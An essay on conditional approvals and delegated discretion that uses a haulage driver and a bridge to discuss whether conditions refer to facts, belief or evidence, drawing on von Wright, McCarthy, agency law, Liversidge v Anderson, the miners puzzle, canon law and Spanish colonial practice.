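# Conditional approval and delegated discretion when the assumed facts are wrong

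## What a conditional approval contains

A conditional approval is permission to take a step provided that certain facts hold. Suppose the manager of a haulage depot tells a driver that he may take a loaded truck over an old bridge this afternoon "if the river is below the mark". At the river, he must decide alone whether her approval covers what he finds. This is easy if the river is low and the bridge is sound, but the wording of the approval starts to matter when something the manager took to be true turns out to be false.

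People give conditional approvals wherever one person is responsible for what another does out of sight. For example, an officer gives them to a patrol, a client to a broker, and a consultant to a junior doctor. Recently, people have also given them to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. The person who grants the authority is the superior, and whoever acts under it is the subordinate. Economists and lawyers call them the principal and the agent.

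### The parts of the approval

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright divides every command, prohibition and permission into six parts. The character of the manager's permission is "may", rather than "ought" or "must not". Its content, the permitted act, is driving the loaded truck across the bridge, and its condition of application is that the river is below the mark. The manager is the authority, the driver is the subject, and the occasion is this afternoon.

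Every permission applies only when there is an opportunity to do the permitted thing, and nobody needs to state this condition. The truck has to be on this side of the river and the bridge has to be standing, just as a window has to be open for an order to shut it to apply. Von Wright calls a permission with no further condition categorical. A hypothetical permission has a further condition, which the speaker must state because the listener could never work it out from the permission's content alone. The level of the river is such a condition, and it is the *stated condition* of the approval.

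The manager also assumed that an engineer had inspected the bridge and that the truck weighed what the load sheet showed. Neither fact is part of the opportunity, since someone can drive an overweight truck onto an uninspected bridge, and she mentioned neither. They are *unstated assumptions*, facts a superior relied on without stating them. Von Wright's six parts do not include them.

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives a reason to think that she could never finish stating the conditions on her approval. McCarthy, a computer scientist, wanted programs to decide what to do by reasoning from common-sense facts. He ran into what he called the qualification problem, which is that a full statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds would need an impractical number of clauses. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone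 can go on adding requirements. McCarthy imagines giving someone the old puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The person objects that the boat might leak and, once leaks are ruled out, that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's answer was that people jump to a conclusion. The boat can be used to cross the river unless something prevents it, and they assume that nothing does unless the facts they have imply otherwise. One more fact can overturn such a conclusion. The jump is safe by convention in a puzzle, but McCarthy pointed out that someone at a real river would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. The manager has jumped to the same kind of conclusion about her bridge, and her approval depends on it.

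The approval has two purposes behind it, which are easy to confuse. The purpose of the trip might be to get feed to a farm before evening. (Armies write this kind of purpose into their orders as commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end.) The purpose of the condition is to keep a heavy truck off the bridge when the water is pushing hard against its piers. A driver who knows only the purpose of the trip has a reason to cross but doesn't know what the mark is for.

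The approval also leaves the driver some *discretion*, so he can judge for himself when in the afternoon to cross, how slowly to drive, and whether to go at all. In *Directives and Norms*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1968) separates rigorous norms from discretionary ones by how they specify their theme, the conduct they concern. The manager's permission is fairly rigorous about the route and discretionary about nearly everything else.

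The *scope* of an approval is the set of actions it covers, and it limits the driver's discretion. Scope is hard to judge when the manager said nothing about an action. Suppose the driver thinks of unloading half the feed and crossing twice. Von Wright would call this permitted in the weak sense, because nobody has forbidden it. It would be permitted in the strong sense only if the manager had considered it and decided to allow it, or if the permission followed from other norms she had issued. Ross disputed von Wright's view that permission cannot be defined as merely the negation of an obligation. Whoever is right, the driver should not treat the manager's silence as a decision.

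A superior can state in advance what her silence means. The rule "whatever I have not forbidden, you may do" works, but von Wright shows that "whatever I have not permitted, I forbid" can be impossible to obey. If she has permitted neither crossing twice nor refraining from it, the rule forbids the driver both, and he must do one or the other. To avoid this, the rule must cover only acts and leave him free to refrain. Few managers state any such rule, so drivers have to guess what silence means.

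The last element is the duty to *refer back*, which means stopping to ask the superior for a new decision before going on. The manager did not mention it, but some legal systems impose a version of it on people who handle another's affairs under a contract of mandate. The German Civil Code lets them depart from instructions if they may assume that the principal would approve if he knew the facts, but they must notify him first. The Swiss Code of Obligations (Federal Act of 30 March 1911) is stricter. It allows a departure only if circumstances prevent them from getting the principal's permission and they may safely assume that he would have given it. A driver on wages may well fall under other rules. Still, both codes put contacting the superior ahead of acting on a guess about her wishes.

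### Orders, rules, warnings and general authority

A conditional approval and a conditional order can use much the same words but have different effects. Had the manager *ordered* the driver to cross if the river was below the mark, the driver would have to explain staying on the near bank. With an approval, he may turn back because he dislikes the look of the deck, without disobeying anyone. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a subordinate who wants to please may treat any permission as an order.

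A *standing rule* would be "trucks may cross whenever the river is below the mark". The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that a master who tells his servant to rise at a certain hour tomorrow gives a particular command, while one who tells him always to rise at that hour lays down a rule. Von Wright agrees that applying to occasions in general is what makes something a rule. The difference affects how much the facts of the day matter, because whoever wrote the rule had no particular afternoon in mind, whereas the manager approved this truck today. The driver may reasonably suppose, perhaps wrongly, that she had today's facts in mind.

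"That bridge is bad when the river is up" is a *warning*, which von Wright does not count as a prescription. It informs the driver but does not change what he is permitted to do. At the other extreme, a *general grant of authority*, such as "get the feed to the farm however you think best", sets the goal and lets the driver choose the means. Crossing when the river is high may then be foolish, but the driver still has the authority to do it, which he would not have if his approval were conditional on the river's level.

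An approval is also less than an assurance. Von Wright grades permissions by how much the authority undertakes. In the weakest kind, she tolerates the act and will not interfere. If she also forbids others to hinder it, the subordinate has a right, and if she commands others to make it possible, he has a claim. The manager has promised at most to tolerate the act. A driver who hears "you may take the bridge" as a guarantee that the bridge can carry him is mistaking her assumption for a promise.

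### Why superiors delegate

None of this would be necessary if the manager drove to the river herself or had the driver phone her from there. Economists and organisation theorists have explained why she does neither.

The subordinate sees more than the manager. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and that it is wasted unless the people who have it make the decisions or help make them. He was arguing against central economic planning, and his point applies less strongly to a depot, where the manager can telephone the driver. But the driver can see the water and the deck at ten past three, and by the time he has described them properly to her, the river will have changed.

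Hayek thought that the "man on the spot" needed some information about the wider picture as well as his local knowledge. In a market, prices provide this information. A buyer of tin needs to know only that tin has become scarcer, not why. The mark on the pier works in a similar way. It may be based on an engineer's calculation about currents and axle weights, but the driver only needs to look at the line. However, a driver who does not know why the line is there cannot tell when it has stopped being a measure of the danger.

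Asking also takes time and uses up the superior's attention. Herbert Simon, in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), observed that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it, and he urged his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours spent reading it. *Attention and Organizations*, a survey of the field by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes his line that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention". If a manager's forty drivers each rang her three times a day for five minutes, she would spend ten hours a day on the telephone. She delegates to leave time for other work, and she keeps her conditions short for the same reason, which is why so much stays unstated.

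Approvals fail so readily because circumstances change. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If the river never moved, the manager could decide about the bridge once, at her desk, without the driver's judgement. Because it does move, she needs him there, and the facts behind her approval may no longer hold by the end of the afternoon. This doesn't settle how much discretion she should grant, a question for which economists have built formal models.

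### Four ways an approval can fail

*The fact was false when the manager gave the approval.* She read the river level from yesterday's sheet, but the river had passed the mark overnight. An unstated assumption can also be false when she approves, for example if the inspection she remembers was of the next bridge downstream.

*The fact changed afterwards.* The river was below the mark when she spoke at noon, but a storm broke in the hills and by three o'clock the water was over it. Nobody made a mistake at noon, but her decision is now out of date, and the driver will probably find out before she does.

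*The condition can have two readings.* Suppose a manager allows a driver to cross a bridge if the river is below the mark on the pier. The pier has two painted lines, one from before the bridge was last repaired and one from after, and the water is between them. The manager and driver may agree on the level to the centimetre and still disagree about whether the driver has permission to cross, and better measurement will not resolve this. The condition can also be ambiguous about time, because it could mean that the river must be below the mark when the truck sets out, or that it must stay below the mark until the truck's back wheels have left the bridge.

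*Something happened that no condition covers.* A barge struck one of the piers during the night. The river is well below both lines, so the stated condition is met on any reading, but the manager would be appalled to hear that the driver had relied on it.

European contract lawyers treat the first three of these separately. The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009), a set of model rules edited by Christian von Bar, Eric Clive and Hans Schulte-Nölke, has one article on mistakes about facts "existing when the contract was concluded", another on later changes of circumstance, and a separate chapter on interpretation. The separation also makes sense for an approval, which need not be a contract, because a fact that was false from the start casts doubt on the superior's decision itself, while a later change only makes it doubtful whether the decision still stands.

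The barge is harder to classify, because the manager could be said to have falsely assumed that the pier was undamaged. The inspection differs because she had it in mind. If someone had asked her that morning what she was relying on, she would have named the inspection, but the barge would not have occurred to her even as an unlikely possibility. McCarthy used his sea monster to make the same observation, that people settle on the normal picture of a situation before they consider such possibilities, let alone give them probabilities. The boundary is not sharp, since a more careful manager would have named more things.

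### Fact and belief

The driver's beliefs also matter in each of these cases. If the condition is about the river itself, there are four combinations of whether it is met and whether the driver believes it is.

| | Driver believes the river is below the mark | Driver believes the river is above the mark |
|---|---|---|
| **River is below the mark** | He may cross, and knows it. | He may cross, but thinks he may not. |
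| **River is above the mark** | He may not cross, but thinks he may. | He may not cross, and knows it. |

When the driver is right about the river, there is little to argue about. He has permission to cross if it is low, and crossing when it is high is disobedience. A driver who wrongly thinks the river is high will most likely wait, and the feed will arrive late. If he crosses anyway, the truck won't end up in the river, though the manager may learn something about him from his willingness to do what he thought was forbidden, even though it was permitted.

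The hard case is the driver who sincerely believes that a high river is low. To him, the situation looks exactly like one in which he has permission to cross. He is already obeying the condition as well as he knows how, so telling him to obey it changes nothing. The threat of punishment can make him check more carefully, but past a certain point it only keeps him off the bridge on days when he could have crossed safely. The manager can fairly demand only honest and careful obedience. This driver gives her that and still takes the truck onto the bridge in high water, which the mark was there to prevent.

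American agency law judges such cases by what the subordinate reasonably believed. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wishes him to act so. The belief must be about the principal's wishes, but a driver who misjudges the river will usually misjudge her wishes too. He may well have had authority to cross with the water over the line, depending largely on whether his belief was reasonable. A driver who glances at the pier through fog from two hundred metres away and one who climbs down and reads the gauge twice, not knowing that it has slipped on its bolts, can both sincerely hold the same false belief, but the second has better grounds for it.

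## Does a condition refer to the facts, to belief or to evidence?

The manager could have meant three things by "if the river is below the mark". On the *fact reading*, the driver may cross only if the river is below it. On the *belief reading*, he may cross if he sincerely believes that it is. On the *evidence reading*, he may cross if he has good grounds for thinking so, even if they mislead him. A careful driver who correctly judges the river to be below the mark has permission on all three readings, so people can give conditional approvals for years without noticing that they never chose between the three.

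Suppose four drivers hear the same words, and all four cross.

| What happened | Fact reading | Belief reading | Evidence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| He reads the gauge twice and thinks the river is low. The gauge has slipped, and the river is high. | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| He glances at the pier through fog and thinks the river is low. It is high. | Not permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
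| He never looks, but feels sure that the river is low. It is. | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| He reads a sound gauge that shows a low river, distrusts it, thinks the river is high and crosses anyway. It is low. | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

If the condition refers to the facts, the most careful of the four had no permission, although the one who never looked did. If it refers to belief, an honest belief is enough, so the man in the fog may cross. The last driver is a problem if it refers to evidence, because he had good grounds but ignored them. Lawyers usually solve this by requiring the belief as well as the grounds, so he had no permission either.

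The limit of a person's authority affects his liability. In *Doswell v Impey* (1823), Chief Justice Abbott explained that someone who acts beyond his limited authority is open to an action for trespass, but someone who acts within it is not, even if he misjudged. The driver who trusted the slipped gauge went beyond his limit if the condition refers to the facts, but made a mistake within it if the condition refers to belief or evidence.

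### The Home Secretary's reasonable cause

On 26 May 1940 Sir John Anderson, the British Home Secretary, signed an order to detain Jack Perlzweig, also known as Robert Liversidge. Regulation 18B, a wartime measure, let the Home Secretary detain people without trial if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they were of hostile origin or associations and that it was therefore necessary to control them. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for Anderson's grounds. The House of Lords ruled against him by four votes to one in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (decided in 1941 but usually cited as 1942, the year it was reported).

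Lord Maugham, for the majority, conceded that without any context the words would mean that reasonable cause existed in fact and that the minister held the belief, but he thought the context changed this. A court might be able to say whether there were grounds for thinking a man had hostile associations, but whether it was "necessary to exercise control" over him was a matter for the executive alone. Maugham reasoned that if judges could not review that question, they could not review the rest either. The minister could also act on hearsay, much of his information would be secret, and he had to report to Parliament every month. Lord Macmillan added that the regulation began "if the Secretary of State has reasonable cause", which is more personal than "if there is reasonable cause".

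The minister therefore only had to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause. On this reading, the condition refers to his belief, although that belief is about his own grounds as well as the man he was detaining.

Lord Atkin dissented. He said that the words "if A has X" make the existence of X a condition, and that "if A has a broken ankle" cannot mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle". He held that reasonable cause is likewise a fact that a third party can determine. He spent most of his speech looking for any text in which the phrase had meant anything else, going through the common law of arrest, thirteen statutes and the Defence Regulations themselves. The drafters of the Regulations had written "if satisfied" wherever they wanted to leave the decision entirely to the minister. They had used those words in the first version of regulation 18B, in September 1939, and replaced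 them in November. Another regulation let a chief of police close premises if he was "satisfied" that there was reasonable cause to believe that people were using them unlawfully, so the drafters evidently knew how to express the meaning that the majority gave regulation 18B.

Atkin was defending the evidence reading, although his ankle example suggests the fact reading. He objected to a condition that only the minister could check, but he accepted that the minister's belief might be false as long as there was reasonable cause for it. If the minister had reasonable grounds for thinking a man was of hostile origin, no court could free the man, even if someone later proved beyond doubt that he was purely British. The man could only complain to the minister and to an advisory committee whose advice the minister could reject. Atkin's test was also not very severe. In the companion case of Benjamin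 Greene, he found that the Home Secretary's sworn statement and the particulars given to Greene established reasonable cause, and he would have left Greene in detention.

Atkin's survey also includes a condition that combines the readings. At common law, a constable could arrest anyone he reasonably suspected of a felony. A private person could do so only if someone had actually committed the felony. A shopkeeper who seized a suspected thief when nobody had stolen anything therefore acted unlawfully, even if his suspicion was reasonable, while a constable who did the same did not. The law presumably put the risk of a constable's honest mistake on the person arrested because a constable has a duty to intervene.

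Later judges mostly preferred Atkin's reading, according to doc.surf's *Liversidge v Anderson*. In *Nakkuda Ali v Jayaratne*, the Privy Council refused to treat the majority's reading as a general rule about the phrase, and in *Ridge v Baldwin* Lord Reid called the case a "very peculiar decision". Lord Diplock later said in *I.R.C. v Rossminster Ltd* that the majority had been wrong and Atkin right.

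### Conditions with a right answer

Even a well-grounded belief does not satisfy some conditions. The Children Act 1989 requires English local authorities to house any "child in need" in their area who "appears to them" to need housing for certain reasons. This is a duty rather than a permission, but it raises the same question about what the condition refers to.

A young man known as A arrived from Afghanistan in November 2007 and gave a date of birth that made him fifteen and a half. Two social workers from Croydon interviewed him and assessed him as an adult. His solicitors then produced a birth certificate, and a paediatrician put his age between fifteen and seventeen. At the time, according to Local Government Lawyer, courts asked whether an authority's conclusion about someone's age was rational, not whether it was correct.

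In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009), counsel for A pointed out that the words "appears to them" apply to the need for accommodation, not to being a child. The equivalent 1948 provision had covered a child "appearing to them to be under the age of seventeen", and Parliament had since dropped those words. Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment, also considered a constable's power to remove a child if he has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. The constable needs only evidence of the danger, but the person he removes must actually be a child. An adult removed by mistake could go to court at once, and the court would have to inquire into his age.

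The court decided unanimously for A. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2009), "child" meant a person who was in fact a child, a question with a right or wrong answer. Whether a child is "in need" depends on value judgements, such as what a reasonable standard of health would be for this child, and Hale thought Parliament had left those to the authority. By the same reasoning, the level of the river is a question of fact, like age, while "if the bridge seems safe enough" would be a matter of judgement, like need.

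Even under the fact reading, people have to rely on evidence. M, whose appeal the court heard with A's, said he was born in December 1989. An immigration judge accepted a paediatrician's report that he was seventeen, while Lambeth's social workers reviewed their own assessment and concluded that he was over twenty. A court settling such a dispute must weigh evidence too. In practice, a condition about the facts lets someone else decide the question again later, perhaps with better evidence, and the second answer replaces the first.

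### What an agent may reasonably infer

In American agency law, by contrast, section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* made an agent's authority depend on what he could reasonably infer that the principal wanted, given what she had conveyed to him and the facts he knew or should have known. Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third)*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, keeps this test and still applies it at the moment the agent decides what to do. It deals separately with his understanding of the principal's words and of her objectives. It extends his authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to those objectives, so an agent driving a package across the country may buy petrol on the way but not a games console. If he knows what she means by her words, he must follow that meaning, even if a reasonable stranger would have understood them differently.

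Good grounds are not enough without the belief. In a case before the Supreme Court of California, Flottemesch, acting for a company called Columbia, had promised someone by contract full commission on certain accounts. The court held that he could have had no implied authority unless he believed he had it, and treated his having only a desk in the general office as one sign that he did not believe this. On this approach, the driver who crossed in defiance of a sound gauge would have no authority, even though the river was low.

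The driver with the slipped gauge probably would have it, because his mistake about the manager's wishes was as reasonable as his mistake about the water. This holds even if the manager was thinking of the river itself, not anyone's evidence about it. She could try to avoid this result by telling him that her permission did not cover a mistaken crossing, but he might still reasonably believe that his crossing was not mistaken.

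Under an older, stricter rule described in Chest of Books' *Form And Execution Of An Agent's Power*, an agent had to follow his exact instructions. If he did "absolutely" what he was authorised to do "conditionally", he did not bind his principal, even if the variation benefited the principal or the agent's motives were good. This rule protects principals but is hard on the people who deal with their agents. Suppose a gallery owner lets a dealer sell a painting if an earlier buyer has withdrawn, and the new buyer has no way to find out whether that has happened. A statute reproduced by Public.Law gives an agent authority to make statements about a fact on which his right to act depends, if the other person could not establish it with reasonable diligence. The new buyer can then rely on the dealer's statement that the earlier buyer has withdrawn, and the risk that the dealer is wrong presumably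 falls on the owner who chose him.

### Ten miners and two shafts

A person can also have authority to do something that he ought not to do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether what someone ought to do depends on the facts or on his evidence. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses an example that makes the choice difficult. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block one, all the water goes into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns.

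| Lives saved | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If each shaft is equally likely to hold the miners, blocking one saves five lives on average, while leaving both open saves nine for certain. Suppose that someone then hears voices in shaft A. If *p* is the probability that the miners are there, blocking A saves 10*p* lives on average, which is more than nine only when *p* is above 0.9. Once the rescuers are sure enough, they ought to block A, even though the miners have not moved.

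The calculation also shows that what counts as "good grounds" depends on the consequences of each choice. If leaving both shafts open would save only six miners, a probability just above 0.6 would be enough. A driver likewise needs better evidence about the river if a mistake would drown him than if it would only wet his brakes.

But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts what everyone has just agreed. Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, traces the contradiction to modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p and "if p, then q".

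Objectivists reply that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, so the rescuers ought to block the correct shaft, even though they cannot tell which it is. G. E. Moore, who held a similar view, allowed that a person may be justified in saying that he ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. This doesn't cover the rescuers, who *know* that leaving both shafts open is not the best option in light of all the facts and should still leave them open. Kolodny and MacFarlane give an everyday example of the same problem. At a blind junction on a country road there is probably no car coming, so speeding through is probably best in light of all the facts, but nobody should do it.

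Subjectivists say that people ought to do what is best given what they know. They must give up the two conditionals and accept only weaker ones, such as "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". They also have trouble explaining advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in A will tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." He seems to disagree with them, but on the subjectivist view their claim was right, because it was about their evidence and not his.

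Many moral philosophers therefore distinguish an objective sense of "ought" from a subjective one. On this view too, the adviser and the rescuers don't really disagree, because they use "ought" in different senses. Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe an adviser who does not know where the miners are but can see how the water will flow. He knows that if the rescuers block A, one miner will now die wherever the miners are, while each of the other options will save either everyone or no one. He tells the rescuers to block A. That is not the best choice given all the facts or given the rescuers' evidence, so the view needs a third sense of "ought" to account for his advice, and would need more for further cases.

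Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to deny that modus ponens always holds. They treat "ought" as relative to a body of information, so that "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is about what to do given information that includes the miners' being in A. It doesn't follow that rescuers who lack that information ought to block A, even if the miners are there. This is a lot to give up to solve one puzzle, so they try to show that modus ponens fails elsewhere too, using Vann McGee's older example from the 1980 American election. If a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since he was the only other Republican in the race. A Republican did win. But Anderson had almost no chance, so it was false that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. Boylan, in *Miners and modals*, shows that the miners puzzle also arises for the "should" of expectation, as in "he should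 be home by now", and argues that the general solution has to use probabilities.

If Kolodny and MacFarlane are right about "ought" and the same holds for "may", then "if the river is low, you may cross" gives permission relative to information that includes the fact that the river is low. On this reading, a driver who doesn't know the level does not have permission just because the river happens to be low. A court that knows more than he did might still decide later whether he was in fact authorised.

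### Truth for authority, evidence for blame

One compromise is to use the facts to decide whether the act was authorised and the evidence to decide whether the actor is to blame. On this view, the driver with the slipped gauge crossed without authority but should not be blamed, while the driver who never looked had authority but deserves a reprimand. The proposal rests on three premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

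This report starts by assuming that a condition in plain words is about whatever it names, so "if the river is low" is about the river. *Croydon* supports this. One objection is that the driver has access only to evidence, so a permission that depends on the truth seems unable to guide him. I do not think this is decisive, because evidence about the river is also evidence about the permission. If he is 95 per cent sure the river is low, he can be 95 per cent sure he may cross, and he can then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Agency law poses a harder problem, because it shows that a workable system can base authority on reasonable belief, and the ordinary meaning of "if" cannot settle which of two people should bear the consequences of an honest mistake.

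The proposal also assumes that blame depends on evidence alone. The driver who disbelieved a sound gauge and crossed anyway is a counterexample. The river was low and he had good evidence that it was, but the manager can fairly blame him for doing what he thought she had not allowed. The premise can be repaired by making blame depend on both what he honestly believed and the evidence he had or should have obtained.

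Finally, the proposal wrongly assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If truth alone gives authority to the driver who never looked, his crossing counts as one that the manager approved, yet she would hardly have agreed to let him guess. People who set conditions normally want someone to check them. If checking is part of what she approved, then authority needs both truth and evidence, as the shopkeeper's power of arrest does. A mine manager's *order* to "block the shaft the men are in" is a more serious problem for the proposal. Rescuers who leave both shafts open know that they are disobeying the order, so under the proposal they are blameless but unauthorised, as though they needed an excuse, even though they did exactly what they ought to have done.

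The compromise works best when a mistake would fall on an outsider and somebody can establish the fact afterwards. A child whom social workers reasonably take for an adult still needs somewhere to live, and their good grounds are no use to him. It works badly between the manager and her driver, since she relied on him to look at the river precisely because she could not see it. There, it is fairer to let an honest and careful reading of the gauge settle his authority as well as his blame. Otherwise he would depend on her ratifying the crossing afterwards. (If someone had obtained her approval with false information, the approval itself might be void, however carefully he read the gauge.)

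She could also have said which interpretation she wanted. If she had said "Cross if the gauge reads below the mark", the condition would depend on what the gauge showed. The driver who read it twice would then have permission under all three interpretations, and she would bear the risk that the gauge had slipped. If she wants him to bear that risk, or to ring her when he has any doubt about the gauge, she has to tell him before he leaves the depot.

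## Unstated assumptions and approvals obtained on false information

The manager's approval also rests on her unspoken belief that an engineer had inspected the bridge, however clearly she words her condition about the river. If he inspected a different bridge, the driver can meet every condition she stated and still be using an approval that she gave by mistake. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked which unstated assumptions are *tacit conditions*, meaning that the approval depends on them although nobody voiced them. Not every assumption can be one, since the manager may also have assumed that it was Tuesday, and nobody thinks the driver should turn back because it is Wednesday.

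In the fourth book of *De beneficiis* ("On Benefits"), the Roman philosopher Seneca argues that every promise has unstated conditions: that the person can keep it, that he ought to, and that things are still as they were. A wise man who agreed to speak for someone in court may refuse after learning that the case would damage his own father, and one who agreed to go on a journey may stay home after hearing that there are bandits on the road. Seneca holds that a man can be accused of breaking his word only if everything is the same as when he promised.

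Taken literally, this would leave few promises binding. If an approval rests on a hundred independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In Seneca's examples, however, evidently only serious changes count. He will go out to a dinner because he promised, even if it is cold, but not if it is snowing, and he will attend a betrothal with indigestion but not with a fever. He gives no rule for deciding which changes are serious. He is also judging his own promises, so he at least knows what he took for granted, while the driver has to work out what somebody else assumed.

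### Grants that rest on a false petition

Roman emperors often governed by rescript, a written answer to a petition. An emperor answering a petitioner from a distant province often had only the petitioner's word for the facts. In the fifth century the emperor Zeno made every rescript conditional on the truth of the petition. Medieval popes also governed by rescript, and their lawyers read this condition into a grant even when the text left it out.

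This solution picks out the few of the ruler's many assumptions that he took from the petition. It puts the risk of a false statement on the petitioner, who is usually best placed to avoid making one.

Canon lawyers call a false statement in a petition *obreption* and the concealment of a truth *subreption*. Under canon 63 of the Vatican's 1983 *Code of Canon Law*, concealment makes a rescript invalid only if the petitioner left out something that "law, style, and canonical practice" require him to mention for the grant to be valid. Even such an omission does not invalidate a favour that the superior granted on his own initiative, presumably because he was not relying on the petition. A false statement makes a rescript invalid only if none of the motivating reasons in the petition is true.

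Suppose the driver had asked the manager for permission to use the bridge and given two reasons: the farm would run out of feed by evening, and the long road round was closed. The canonical test and the question "would she have approved had she known?" give different results.

| What was wrong | Result under canon 63 | Would she have approved had she known? |
|---|---|---|
| The farm had plenty of feed and the road was open. | Invalid | Almost certainly not |
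| The farm needed feed, but the road was open. | Valid, because one reason was true | No, she would have sent him by road |
| He hid the fact that her deputy had refused him that morning. | Invalid if drivers are required to mention a refusal | It depends on why the deputy refused |
| A barge had hit a pier, and neither of them knew. | Valid | No |

The refusal has a close parallel in canon 65. If a vicar general (a bishop's deputy) refuses someone a favour, and that person then gets it from the bishop without mentioning the refusal, the grant is invalid whether or not the refusal would have mattered to the bishop.

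The canonical test is therefore easier to apply than the counterfactual one, and people who rely on a grant can be fairly confident that it is valid. But the test can be too lenient. The driver keeps his permission because the farm happened to need feed, even though he got it only because of his lie about the road. The test can also be too harsh, because canon 63 contains no exception for honest mistakes. Canon 61 lets one person request a rescript for another without the other's assent, so the recipient may hold an invalid grant because of a statement he never made.

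The canon also sets when the reason must be true. If the grant takes effect directly, the motivating reason must be true when the superior makes the grant. If the superior has entrusted it to an *executor*, someone who puts it into effect, the reason must be true when the executor acts. A manager who gives the driver permission at noon has approved the trip if the farm needs feed then. If she instead tells a watchman to let him onto the bridge, the farm must still need feed at three, when the watchman lifts the barrier. Using the later time makes sense where the executor can check the reason again, which is one reason to have an executor.

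Roman law protected some grants even if they were obtained by lies. Once a court had approved the ground for freeing a slave and the slave was free, people could not usually challenge his freedom by alleging false representations, according to a ruling translated by Scott (1932) in *The Enactments of Justinian*. *Conjectures and Criticism in Book 1 of the Codex Justinianus* calls Scott's translation "notoriously unreliable", so its exact wording is weak evidence. The rule is easy to defend because a court had already had its chance to examine the facts, and reversing the grant would have returned to slavery a person who might not have lied. A similar difficulty arises when a truck has already crossed a bridge, because invalidating the driver's permission cannot undo the crossing.

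### "I obey but do not comply"

A superior can also be misinformed without a false petition. The kings of Spain sent orders to places they had never seen, and their officials there could suspend an order with the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not comply". Phelan's *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (2018), a translation of his 1960 article, traces the formula to the Roman idea that a prince cannot command an injustice. The official said "I obey" to recognise the king's authority and "I do not comply" to take responsibility for postponing the order until the king had heard about conditions he might not have known of.

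Book 2, title 1 of the *Recopilación de Leyes de las Indias*, the collection of colonial law completed in 1680, required ministers and judges to obey but not carry out royal orders affected by obreption or subreption, and to tell the king why at the first opportunity. An official who merely thought an order harmful had to carry it out, even while someone petitioned against it, unless doing so would cause open scandal or irreparable damage.

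Officials who used the formula had to justify themselves at once to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies under the king. The Council could then repeat the order or change it in light of their explanation. Canon law has a milder version of this procedure. An executor with no discretion may refuse to carry out an act only if it is clearly void, its conditions are unmet or there is some other grave reason. But if circumstances make it a bad time to carry out the act, canon 41 requires the executor to suspend it and inform the issuer immediately.

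A Mexican land dispute shows why a ruler might want his officials to hesitate. In September 1690 the royal notary Juan Rodríguez went to Tlaxcala to put a Spaniard named Juan Moreno de Acevedo in possession of a field, on the orders of the *audiencia*, the high court in Mexico City. Residents of two Indian towns, who had been fighting Moreno's claim for years, were waiting there. Rodríguez could not match the field to the description in the order. He told Moreno that he would not "burden his conscience" by awarding the land in error, and left. *The Theater of Conscience in the “Living Law” of the Indies* (Owensby, 2015) takes this account from the towns' petition, so it comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

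Moreno looked for another notary. The towns then asked the audiencia to suspend the order because of Rodríguez's refusal. It rescinded the order and forbade Moreno to plough the land while the case continued, on pain of a 500-peso fine. The towns won the land in 1706. To refuse, Rodríguez only had to see that the order described a different field. He did not need to work out who owned the land or what the judges would have decided had they been there. His refusal would have achieved little if a second notary had completed the ceremony before the audiencia heard about the refusal. Canon 65 deals with a similar problem by stopping petitioners from hiding one refusal while they look for a more obliging superior.

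The labour decrees of 1601 and 1609 are much harder to judge. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 had killed a large part of Mexico's Indian population, and the survivors were under heavy pressure to feed everyone else. The Crown ordered drastic cuts in the work that colonists could demand of them. The viceroys and the audiencia accepted many of the Crown's reasons but thought the cuts would cause famine in the cities, so they obeyed and did not comply. They may have been right about the famine. But the people the decrees were meant to protect had to go on working while the officials and the Council exchanged letters. Suspending an order is not neutral for the people it would have helped, even if it seems only to keep things as they are.

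Phelan describes how officials could abuse the formula by invoking it again when the Council repeated an order, hoping that the order would get lost in the bureaucracy. He also points out that the Council often overrode local conditions deliberately. In such cases the king's advisers knew the facts and had decided against the officials, who could still write back as though the king did not know them.

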